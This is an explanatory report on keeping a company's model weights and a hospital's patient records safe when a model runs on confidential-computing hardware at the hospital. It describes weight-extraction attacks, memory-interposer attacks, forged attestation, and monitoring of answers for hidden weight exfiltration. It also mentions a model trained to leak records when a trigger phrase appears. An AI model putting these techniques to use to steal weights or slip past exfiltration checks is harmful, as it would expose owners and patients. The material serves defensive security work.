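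The company does not need oblivious RAM for ordinary matrix multiplication, because the order of access is already fixed. It could use oblivious RAM for the token table, or read the whole table for each lookup if the table is small enough. It could also choose versions of the activation functions that always access the same memory. Oblivious RAM does not hide the number of accesses, so the hospital could still estimate a prompt's length.

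### What the answers reveal

Even if the hardware leaked nothing, the hospital could try to work out the weights from the model's answers. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* reports that an earlier query-only attack needed around 100 queries per parameter for simple classifiers. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight example would take seven trillion queries. Recovering a whole large model exactly is therefore unrealistic with this method, but an attacker can sometimes recover part of it with far fewer queries.

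Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The list z may have 100,000 scores, while h has only a few thousand numbers. An attacker who collects enough score lists can calculate how many of them are linearly independent, which gives the length of h. The same calculation yields W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack needs the scores, or settings that let customers raise and lower the chance of particular tokens. The company can make the attack much harder by returning only text.

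A model's text output is still enough to train an imitation of it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training smaller public models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. DeepSeek owned R1, but a customer could use the same method to imitate another company's model. The examples included R1's written reasoning, so a company that shows only final answers gives an imitator less to learn from.

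An imitation learns only the tasks that the queries cover. If the hospital asks only for summaries, it may get a good summariser but not the rest of the model's abilities. To match the accuracy of a small image classifier that returned no confidence scores, Yuan and colleagues needed at least 80% as many queries as the classifier had training examples. When they started from the weights that HyperTheft had produced, they needed about 15%. A partial leak from the hardware can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries a thief needs.

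Any query limit has to allow normal work. A hospital that requested 2,000 summaries a day would collect 800,000 in about 13 months, and none of its queries would look suspicious.

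## What an operator with physical access can do

The hospital's administrators can attack protected hardware with software alone, but its staff can also open the server. They can remove a memory module, put a small circuit board in its socket and plug the module into the board without anyone at the company noticing. The company therefore needs to know whether a TEE can protect the weights from someone with physical access.

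WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop are attacks that use an interposer, in this case a board placed between a processor and its memory. Researchers disclosed them between autumn 2025 and September 2026. All four work against Intel's protected hardware, and all except WireTap also affect AMD's.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to memory, so an interposer can record only ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to repeating ciphertext, which HyperTheft also exploited. Intel's and AMD's current designs both have this weakness. Intel's TDX and AMD's ciphertext hiding keep host software from reading the ciphertext, but they can't stop an interposer from reading it.

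An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat needs other information to learn the value. If they know what a program wrote to an address at one moment, they can record the ciphertext and recognise that value whenever it returns there. With enough of these records, they have a dictionary for translating ciphertext into plaintext. In its notice on the two DDR4 attacks, Intel says WireTap builds such a dictionary for data with few possible values.

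This would be a poor way to copy 140 gigabytes of weights, because each 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights and the attacker would need separate dictionary entries for every address. A cryptographic key is a much better target because it is short and programs often process it a few bits at a time.

### TEE.fail

*Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes TEE.fail, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They tapped a server's memory for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. TEE.fail was also the first such attack on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

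The equipment used in the TEE.fail attack could watch only one memory channel, while a TDX server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total. The researchers therefore modified the host's operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. An outside thief would first have to gain control of the operating system, but the hospital's administrator already has it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes an account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

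The main target was a small Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX evidence. To make a signature, the program processes a secret number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. By matching ciphertexts, the attacker can tell which entry was selected and so what the bits were. Chuang and colleagues recovered the program's signing key, the provisioning certification key, after watching it sign once. The machine had all of Intel's updates and the best attestation status, so a broker would have had no reason to distrust it.

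Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on, and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's signing code already runs in constant time, as AMD advises, but this does not help if the attacker can recognise the values that the code reads. These keys belonged to software in the VM. The attestation keys that they report extracting all came from Intel machines, which, according to Sakurai, keep attestation keys in main memory.

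### Attacks that alter the memory

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it. Battering RAM behaves like ordinary memory while the server starts, so it passes the processor's startup checks. It later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works.

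The design of DDR5 largely prevents this kind of redirection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, describes another method, in which an interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly. Because the encryption doesn't provide freshness, the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. AEGIS and early versions of SGX used a tree of hashes to detect old data, but current server TEEs don't have one.

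| Attack | Server memory | Protected hardware affected | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Records encrypted traffic | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects addresses | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Discards writes | $159 in parts |

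The WireTap figure is the upper end of a range that Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives for the two DDR4 attacks. The DDRop figure assumes a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly. DDRop's designers have published the circuit boards and firmware, so a later attacker could skip most of the research.

DDRop would also be harder to notice than TEE.fail, which needed the memory to run below normal speed. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely in software.

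On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The host could then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, and the VM's attestation status did not change. In the hospital's server, this memory would contain the model's key, and also the weights if the loader had not yet erased its copy.

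The researchers showed this result only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a check value to each block of memory and should prevent one VM from corrupting another in this way. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

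### Getting the model's key with forged evidence

Reading a protected VM's memory is one way to get the weights. Someone who has stolen a provisioning certification key from an Intel server can instead ask the company's broker for the model's key, using an ordinary computer without a TEE. The stolen key lets them certify a signing key of their own and sign whatever evidence they like. In the notation used earlier for the key release, the broker's checks would go as follows:

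| Check | Why the forged request passes |
|---|---|
| The signature σ is valid and its certificates lead back to Intel | The stolen key is genuine, and Intel has not revoked its certificate |
| r equals H(pk ‖ n ‖ G), and n is recent and unused | The forger receives the current n, creates a key pair, obtains a GPU report G and computes r |
| m is among the approved measurements | The forger copies an approved value into the evidence |
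| s shows that debugging is off | The forger fills in the required settings |
| G shows an approved GPU state | The report comes from a genuine confidential GPU in another computer |

The broker then sends Enc(pk, K). The forger has the matching private key on an ordinary disk, so they can recover K and decrypt the model file.

Each check works as designed, but the nonce, measurements and settings count as proof only if a protected processor filled them in. The signature is the broker's only evidence that one did.

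The link between processor and GPU fails for the same reason. Normally, the approved software in the VM checks that report G comes from its own GPU before using it to compute r. Forging a request doesn't involve running this software, so the forger can include a report from any GPU. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protection.

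An H100 keeps the model's weights in memory inside its package, which is difficult to tap. But an operator does not have to read that memory if the broker sends the model's key to a machine without an H100.

### One server or every deployment

An attacker who reads the memory of one server gets that server's secrets, which can also be useful beyond it. Secret, a blockchain network that protects its contracts with SGX, shares one master key among all its validators. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a single validator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any evidence.

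A company that encrypts its model with the same key for every hospital has a similar problem. Giving each hospital its own key would help the company trace a leak but would not limit the damage, because the decrypted weights are the same everywhere.

An attestation key stolen from one processor works against any broker that accepts that processor, whatever model or program the broker protects, so the theft can affect companies that have never dealt with the hospital. The thief could buy a server just to take its key. To steal the model, they would still need the encrypted file and a way to send requests to the broker, both of which the hospital has.

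DDRop can forge attestation evidence without stealing a key. The attacker starts their own backdoored VM, then overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved VM. The processor signs the false measurement, and the VM passes attestation. The stronger integrity mode does not prevent this, because the attacker is altering their own VM. The forgery works only from the machine with the interposer, so it is less portable than a stolen key, but it would be hard to trace because no key has leaked for Intel to revoke.

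Researchers have also forged AMD's attestation evidence with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich in which malicious startup firmware misroutes memory traffic inside the processor. As a result, the table that records the owner of each memory page never receives its proper contents, although the processor reports a successful start. The host can then read protected VMs and forge attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack that does the same by routing the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

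*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A firmware update normally gives the chip a new attestation key, but someone with the seed could presumably derive that key as well.

### What the chip makers say

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a paper it published in 2021, which placed such attacks outside the protection of its memory encryption. The encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore does not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.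 SC Media reports that both companies responded to DDRop the same way.

NVIDIA's reference architecture excludes physical attack too, which is strange for a product meant for customers' buildings.

AMD has, however, fixed attacks that fall within the protection it promises. Its threat model treats startup firmware as untrusted, so that protection covered Fabricked, and AMD released firmware updates. AMD also fixed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that needed brief access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the firmware updates for BadRAM and also recommends physical security. The company should therefore require the hospital's server to run current firmware before its broker releases a key, although this does not protect against an interposer.

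The chip makers had stated these limits before the attacks appeared, so they did not mislead anyone who read the technical documents. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Both points are correct. If the company relies on TEEs to keep its weights from the building's owner, it is relying on protection that Intel and AMD say they do not provide.

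### Approving individual machines

A broker normally accepts any genuine processor of a suitable type. It could instead keep a list of approved machines, since current processors have a unique identifier that appears in their attestation evidence or certificates. Sakurai's TEE Anchor builds such a list from certificates:

1. The organisation that manages a machine verifies its evidence and extracts the identifier.
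2. It signs a certificate for that identifier.
3. When the machine requests a key, the verifier carries out the usual attestation and then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate.

This check stops an attacker who uses their own server. Even if they have stolen that server's attestation key, the chip maker's certificate links the key to the wrong identifier. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about five milliseconds on TDX.

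Intel has a similar system for SGX and TDX. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe it in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a special signing key for its machines, but Sakurai finds no clear way for other organisations to get one.

Approving machines also addresses a weakness in attested connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying evidence to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting data to a malicious server. Sakurai argues that if the evidence includes the server's certificate, the attacker needs a private key from inside a TEE, which in practice requires a physical attack. If so, the company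 would be safe from this diversion if the attacker couldn't physically reach any approved machine.

But the hospital's server would be on the company's list, because it is supposed to run the model. If the hospital steals the attestation key from that server, the evidence it forges carries an approved identifier. Sakurai's threat model excludes this case by assuming that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines.

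### Proving where a machine is

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes using attestation to show which data centre a machine is in. The system uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records how the host started. The data centre's owner certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the records from the TPM and the confidential VM match. This should prevent an attacker from combining evidence from two machines. The team tested the design on TDX machines at Google Cloud and proved it secure under formal assumptions.

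One of these assumptions is that the data centre's owner guards its machines and has no interest in attacking them. A large cloud provider would probably lose more by being caught stealing a customer's secrets than it could gain from them. If the hospital rented servers from such a provider, proof of location would protect the company against the hospital secretly moving the model to its own hardware. But when the servers are in the hospital, the proof only confirms that the model is in the building where the company fears an attack.

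The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register that links processors to physical locations. According to Sakurai, its evidence can include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority has to approve each new machine. An inspector could confirm that the hospital's server contained no interposer on the day of the visit, but someone could install one afterwards.

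### Seals and revocation

Elod, a user of Intel's support forum who was evaluating the effects of TEE.fail, asked whether an organisation could renew a server's keys, inspect the server and then lock it away. This plan is sensible if the organisation itself holds the key to the lock. The company could also ship a sealed server to the hospital, but the seal would only help if the company inspected it regularly, and the weights might already have been stolen by the time it found the seal broken.

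A case that erased all keys as soon as someone opened it would be stronger. Some hardware security modules work like this, but it is harder to build for a large server that needs cooling and replacement parts. Whenever a technician replaced a faulty memory module, the hospital would also be without summaries until the company approved the server again.

Revocation limits the harm from a stolen attestation key only if someone knows it was stolen, and a thief has good reason to hide the theft. Intel can revoke its certificates so that they fail verification. With TEE Anchor, the organisation that approved the machine can also withdraw its own certificate without waiting for Intel. Neither step recovers a model that the thief has already decrypted. Renewing the keys does not fix the machine, since the same attack could extract the new ones.

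### Memory encryption with freshness

The attacks would be much harder if the ciphertext c depended not only on the key k, the address a and the value v, but also on a counter t that increased with every write:

c = E(k, a, t, v)

Writing the same value twice would then produce different ciphertexts, so the attacker could no longer build a dictionary. If the processor also kept a reliable record of the counter t and checked each block against it, it would detect a discarded write, because the old data would have the wrong counter.

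Intel dropped replay protection from SGX to support more protected memory, up to a terabyte according to Chuang and colleagues. The processor would need a counter for each 64-byte block, and a terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks. It can't hold that many counters itself, so it would have to store most of them in the same memory and protect them against replay too, which requires more reads and writes.

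TDX's cryptographic integrity mode does not detect when an attacker discards a write, because the old data keeps its old check value and the two still match. Intel recommends the mode against Battering RAM because it can detect data that the attacker has moved from another address.

Intel has said that it can't add freshness to existing processors with an update. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) names two fundamental solutions: stronger cryptography and memory integrated closely with the processor. Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger cryptography for their servers. Integrating the memory makes the wires hard to reach, as in the H100's package, but limits how much memory a server can have. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

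### Should the owner keep frontier weights in its own buildings?

The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks on a TEE uneconomic. But a few hundred dollars of equipment, or even a few months of an expert's time, costs very little compared with the millions of dollars needed to train a leading model. The hospital can also practise on its own server, and the company may never find out that an attack succeeded. One successful attack at any customer's site is enough to expose the model permanently.

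RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights advises developers to keep all copies on a few access-controlled and monitored systems. Each hospital that receives the model adds a system the company cannot monitor properly. RAND also says that a TEE protecting the most dangerous models should withstand physical attack, and none of the processor TEEs in these four attacks did. If the company guards the building, however, an attacker has to get past its guards before using an interposer, and the TEE still protects the weights against dishonest administrators and stolen passwords.

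Some customers need to process their data locally. If patient records can't leave a hospital, for example, the hospital can't use a model in the company's data centre, however well the company guards the weights. Moving the computation there would also give the company's staff physical access to the server that processed the records, and they could use the same attacks to read them. The hospital, rather than the company, would then have to trust the other party's guards.

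A hospital is also less likely to steal the model than an anonymous thief is, because it has signed a contract, has a reputation to lose, and has few employees who could carry out an attack like TEE.fail. These constraints offer less protection against a single technician whom a competitor or a foreign government has paid.

If the rules allow it, the two sides could use a data centre that neither of them controls. Proof of location would then be useful to both, provided they trusted the owner. If the records have to stay in the hospital, the company should assume that a determined operator could extract whatever model it sends. That probably rules out its most capable model. An older model, or a small one trained only to write summaries, is a more reasonable risk, because its theft would do less damage and newer models will eventually make it less valuable.

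## How a customer can trust code it may not read

The company worries mainly about physical attacks by the hospital. The hospital has reason to worry about the company too, because it has to give patient records to a program it is not allowed to read. Attestation shows that the machine is running the approved program, but not that the program is harmless.

NVIDIA promises in its reference architecture that the model provider "does not see the inputs or outputs". This is true only if the approved program has no way to send them.

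### An approved program that copies records

Suppose the company's VM image contains a diagnostic feature that sends every prompt and answer to the company's server. An engineer may have added it to investigate errors and forgotten to remove it. The company measures the image and registers the result as a reference value. When the hospital starts the VM, the processor signs a measurement that matches this value, the GPU is in confidential mode and debugging is off. The broker therefore releases the key, and the VM soon starts sending patient records to the company.

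Another faulty image could leak prompts without opening a connection, by writing each one to a log that the hospital's monitoring system then passes to an outside contractor. Its measurements would also be correct.

Protected hardware makes both faults harder to find. On an ordinary server, an administrator could examine the program's memory or attach a debugger, but a confidential VM prevents this. The program can also encrypt its outgoing traffic, so a network monitor shows only how much data leaves and where it goes.

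NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes from its scope malicious images supplied by the model provider, applications that log prompts, and vulnerable serving code, which a specially crafted document might be able to take over. It also lists the model provider as the party trusted to define the approved program.

### Agreeing on rules instead of reading the code

NVIDIA argues that the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed files, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key.

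A signature shows who supplied a file, so even the faulty image in the example would have a valid signature. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that the recipient first decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If the signer turns out to have made a false claim, the recipient can trust them less in future. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not undo a leak of records.

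Network rules give the hospital more protection because it can enforce them from outside the VM. If its firewall allows connections only to the doctors' computers, the diagnostic feature can't reach the company, whatever the secret code contains. A hospital that rents its servers would have to rely on the hosting company's firewall.

The connection to the key broker is harder to close. If the company runs the broker on its own premises, the VM has to exchange encrypted messages with it that the hospital cannot read. At four bytes per token, a 10-kilobyte message can hold about eight 300-token summaries. Putting the broker in the hospital removes this connection to the company, but it could also give the hospital access to the company's key. Alternatively, a small, public loader could handle these messages and keep the secret code away from the connection.

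Logging rules are harder to enforce because the secret program controls what gets logged. The hospital can keep the logs in the building and read samples, which would probably catch the careless engineer but might not catch a malicious program that encoded records as harmless-looking error numbers.

### Source review and reproducible builds

NVIDIA accepts that some deployments need more than agreed rules, especially if the code handles regulated data. It suggests source review, an outside audit, a review of the list of software components, or evidence from reproducible builds. Patient records are regulated, so the hospital should probably ask for some of these. The company supplying the code could let an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement.

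The auditor reads source code, but the hospital runs a compiled image, and the two may not match. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes how an attacker exploited this kind of gap in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression package. Maintainers of such projects often add generated files to the archive they send to people who build the software. The attacker hid a malicious file in that archive. It never appeared in the public source repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. The file let attackers compromise vulnerable servers running OpenSSH, a remote-login program.

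A reproducible build always produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same source. Developers achieve this by removing anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. The auditor can then build the image from the reviewed source, compute its measurement and compare it with the reference value. If the two match, the hospital knows that the attested image came from the code the auditor read.

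Some software is difficult to build this way. *Attestable builds* proposes compiling it inside a TEE instead, so that the hardware can attest that the result came from the source. This could also suit secret code, because the auditor would not have to repeat the build.

Neither method helps if the auditor misses a fault. The diagnostic feature should be easy to find, but a subtle flaw in a GPU library may not be.

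### Publishing everything except the weights

If an auditor reviews the code under a confidentiality agreement, the hospital still has to take someone else's word. If the company publishes the code, the hospital can choose its own auditor, and one good review can serve every customer who receives the same image.

Cohere has taken this route with Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment. Cohere (2026) launched the service in January, and an encrypted version followed in September. Model Vault is the hosted service mentioned earlier, so the hospital's records would have to leave the building. Cohere's *Supported models* also lists only models that run on a single H100, which would be too small for the 140-gigabyte example. But a Model Vault customer has the same problem as the hospital, because it sends confidential text to a program that someone else wrote.

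Cohere's *Remote Attestation* acknowledges that attested code "still has to be trustworthy". It describes the VM image, the serving program and the rules for running containers as open source and reproducibly built, so anyone can rebuild them and compare the measurements. A small program on the customer's side checks the attestation and refuses to send data if the measurements are wrong. On AMD machines, it also checks that each set of approved measurements has a signature tied to a public log, which should make it harder to secretly give one customer a special version. Cohere's web dashboard also shows the attestation status, but Cohere warns that this does not prove which machine served a request.

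It is unclear how much of the code was public when the encrypted version launched. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported on launch day that Cohere "plans" to open-source the full serving stack so that auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data, but Cohere's documentation describes the code as already open. A customer should find the source for the exact version it uses and rebuild it before relying on either statement.

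Cohere says that outsiders cannot audit certain firmware and virtual-device components from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform, although attestation does show their version. Updates also mean more work for the auditor, because any change to the image, model or configuration changes the measurements, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. A customer who accepts a new release without a new review is again relying on the supplier's signature.

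The company may not have to write its own public server. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source framework for TDX and the H100 that combines attestation of both processors with verifiable logs of the software. Its prototype ran Llama-3 8B with vLLM.

### A public verifier for secret code

If the serving code has to stay secret, a program inside the TEE could inspect it on the hospital's behalf. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for SGX, called CAT-SGX. In one scenario, a drug company uses a secret algorithm to search a hospital's records for trial candidates. The hospital inspects a small public verifier, which checks the secret program against agreed rules before that program runs.

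The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules. Such a proof can be 1,000 times as long as the program. CAT-SGX uses simple checks inside the program instead:

1. The company compiles its program with a special compiler. The compiler inserts a short check at each risky operation and lists the places to which the program may jump indirectly.
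2. The hospital and the company each attest the public verifier.
3. The company sends the encrypted program into the enclave.
4. The verifier follows the paths through the machine code. It rejects the program if a check is missing or if a jump could skip one.
5. The program runs, and stops if it fails a check.

The hospital does not have to trust the company's compiler, because the verifier would notice a missing check.

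| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| P0 | Communicating except through approved functions, which encrypt the output and can limit its length |
| P1 and P2 | Writing outside the enclave, directly or through the stack |
| P3 | Changing the enclave's security-critical data |
| P4 | Altering the program after the verifier has checked it |
| P5 | Jumping past a check |
| P6 | Continuing to run when the host interrupts the enclave too often |

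For example, the check for P1 compares the destination of each write with the enclave's boundaries, so a program that tried to copy a record into ordinary memory would stop. P6 also protects the company against single-stepping.

These rules would have stopped both faulty images. P0 can restrict the program to functions that encrypt messages for the data owner. The diagnostic feature then could not send readable records to the company, and the program would have no function for writing a log file. In the drug trial, the answer goes to an outsider, so the hospital could limit it to a single bit that shows whether suitable patients exist. A summary needs far more than one bit, but it goes to the hospital's own doctors.

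The trusted software has fewer than 2,000 lines of new code, plus libraries, and compiles to 1.9 megabytes. In ten standard benchmarks, enforcing P1 to P6 made programs 5% to 40% slower, and the neural network was 23% slower. The paper's abstract gives 23% as the maximum, but some of its results are higher.

The verifier does not check what the program computes, so a program that wrote dangerously wrong summaries would pass. Liu and colleagues also do not defend against some side-channel attacks, including those on the shared processor cache that cause no interruptions. Their prototype compiles C programs for an ordinary processor, and they discuss multithreading support only as an extension. The hospital's model server mixes Python, many threads and GPU programs, so CAT-SGX could not check it without much more work.

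### A sandbox inside the TEE

A sandbox can restrict what a program does without anyone examining the program's code. A public program in the TEE could run the secret code in a sandbox with no network or disk access, give it a prompt and collect the answer. The hospital would then need to inspect only the public program and the sandbox.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a sandbox to test secret models. Suppose an auditor wants to measure how often the company's summaries are wrong. The company won't reveal the weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test records, since the company could train the model to pass. The test would work like this:

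1. The company and the auditor each attest a TEE that runs a public image. The company then uploads its encrypted model M, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code AC and test data AD.
2. The TEE decrypts the uploads and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the TEE's own work.
3. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of M, AC and AD to the result R, and publishes it in a public log.
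4. When a TEE later loads the model for customers, it compares the model's hash with the published statement and stops if they differ.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and R.

Steps 4 and 5 prevent the company from passing the test with one model and shipping another. Each user's session runs in a fresh enclave with no permanent storage, which is meant to stop one user's prompts from reaching the next user.

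The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, which could use only CPUs. The team compressed Llama-3.1 8B to four bits per weight to save memory and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

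Processing in the enclave was about 2.2 times as expensive as on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and about 48 times as expensive as on the GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that matches the processor without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, a 300-token summary would take almost three minutes. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they have not built that version.

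They measured scores, speed and cost, but reported no attempts to break out of the sandbox. A sandbox also adds software that the hospital has to trust. Liu and colleagues put the core library of Ryoan, an earlier sandbox for SGX, at around 19 megabytes, ten times the size of their own system. The choice of sandbox also matters to the company, because WebAssembly runtimes such as TWINE restrict a program well but expose much of its code through side channels.

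### Treating the weights as data

The most practical arrangement is to publish the loader and serving code in a reproducible form and keep only the weights secret. The auditor reviews the code for each release. The auditor doesn't have to see the weights, because they enter the VM as numbers for the public code to multiply and cannot open a connection or write to a log by themselves. Schnabl and colleagues also distinguish between code and weights. They don't need the extra sandbox if the model's structure is public, because its code can then be part of the inspected image.

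A company that already uses an open-source server such as vLLM loses little by publishing its serving code, but some companies consider theirs a trade secret. NVIDIA says its architecture gives the provider exclusive control of "model weights and source code", so it is meant for these companies too. Such a company could publish most of its code and confine the rest. For example, a secret scheduling method could run in a sandbox that receives the length of each request but not its text. Secret GPU programs are harder to confine because they have to process the customer's records themselves.

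The company also has to make sure that its model file contains only data. Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, can contain instructions that run while the file loads. If the public loader accepts pickle files, a secret model file can run code that the auditor never reviewed. The loader should accept only formats that hold no code, such as Safetensors. Some models also come with their own Python files, which need the same review as the rest of the code.

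Weights can still cause harm through the model's behaviour. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, point out that a model inside a TEE can reveal confidential inputs in its answers. This matters little if only the patient's own doctor reads the summary, but much more if outside researchers can question the model about many patients. Duddu and He therefore train the model to resist such questions and check its answers before releasing them.

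A model that can send emails or browse the web is even riskier, because someone could have trained it to send out records whenever a certain phrase appears. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that untrusted models can leak data even on a customer's own servers, though Cohere sells competing models. The hospital needs only summaries, so the public serving code should not give the model tools like these.

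The company can also prove some facts about its weights without revealing them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses TDX and an H100 to produce signed evidence of how a model was trained, modified or tested. Producing this evidence added less than 11% to the time common operations took. The hospital would still need an authority it trusts to say which models or datasets are acceptable.

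### Weights that leave in ordinary answers

Faulty serving code can also leak the company's weights. Answers have to leave the VM, so an attacker who takes control of the serving code can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The attacker might be someone at the hospital who has found a flaw in the published source.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes recomputing answers on a separate trusted server and flagging those that the model was unlikely to produce. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model through a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. In the hospital, the checking server would need both the weights and the patient records, so it would have to be another TEE in the same building.

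The hospital's normal traffic is too small to carry the weights out quickly. At four bytes per token, 2,000 summaries of 300 tokens come to 2.4 megabytes a day, so copying all 140 gigabytes would take about 160 years even if every byte carried stolen weights. The company can keep traffic this low by having a separate program limit the length and number of answers.

But the key to the encrypted model is at most 32 bytes long, and the hospital already has the encrypted file. A single answer could leak the whole key, and neither a limit on output nor occasional checks would reliably prevent that. The loader should therefore keep the key away from the serving code and erase it before the first request arrives.

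## What protected deployment costs in speed and upkeep

In published tests, the slowdown from running a language model on confidential GPUs ranges from nothing measurable to 87%. The largest losses come from serving software that hasn't been adapted to confidential mode. One such program lost 39% of its speed, and at that loss a hospital that would otherwise need ten GPUs would have to buy six or seven more. With adapted software, most tests on recent GPUs show a loss below 10%, which is small compared with other methods. Amulet's disguised weights made models take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long, and homomorphic encryption needs over a minute on an H100 to process a short prompt.

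### Where the time goes

A confidential GPU computes on decrypted weights, so protection barely slows the arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces nearly all the slowdown to sending data and commands over an encrypted connection.

Some of it goes on launching kernels on the GPU. The processor sends a command for each launch, and in confidential mode the command travels over an encrypted channel. On a B200, a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on eight requests at once. Each step added one token to every answer and took about 185 launches, so protection should add

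185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

An unprotected step took 4.51 milliseconds and a protected one took 6.79, which matches the estimate. Throughput fell by a third.

The delay per launch does not depend on how much work the kernel does, so it slows small models and small batches by a larger percentage. If a larger model or batch made each step last 22 milliseconds, the same 2.27 milliseconds would add only about 10%.

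The formula can underestimate the delay. In a synthetic test with 181 kernel launches per step, protection added 3.7 milliseconds instead of the predicted 2.2. With eight GPUs in confidential mode, a launch took about 31 microseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph and launching them with one command. In the synthetic test, a graph of the whole step reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

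The serving program also has to copy each new token from the GPU to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the program waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. A patch moves the copying to a separate worker so the main program can continue.

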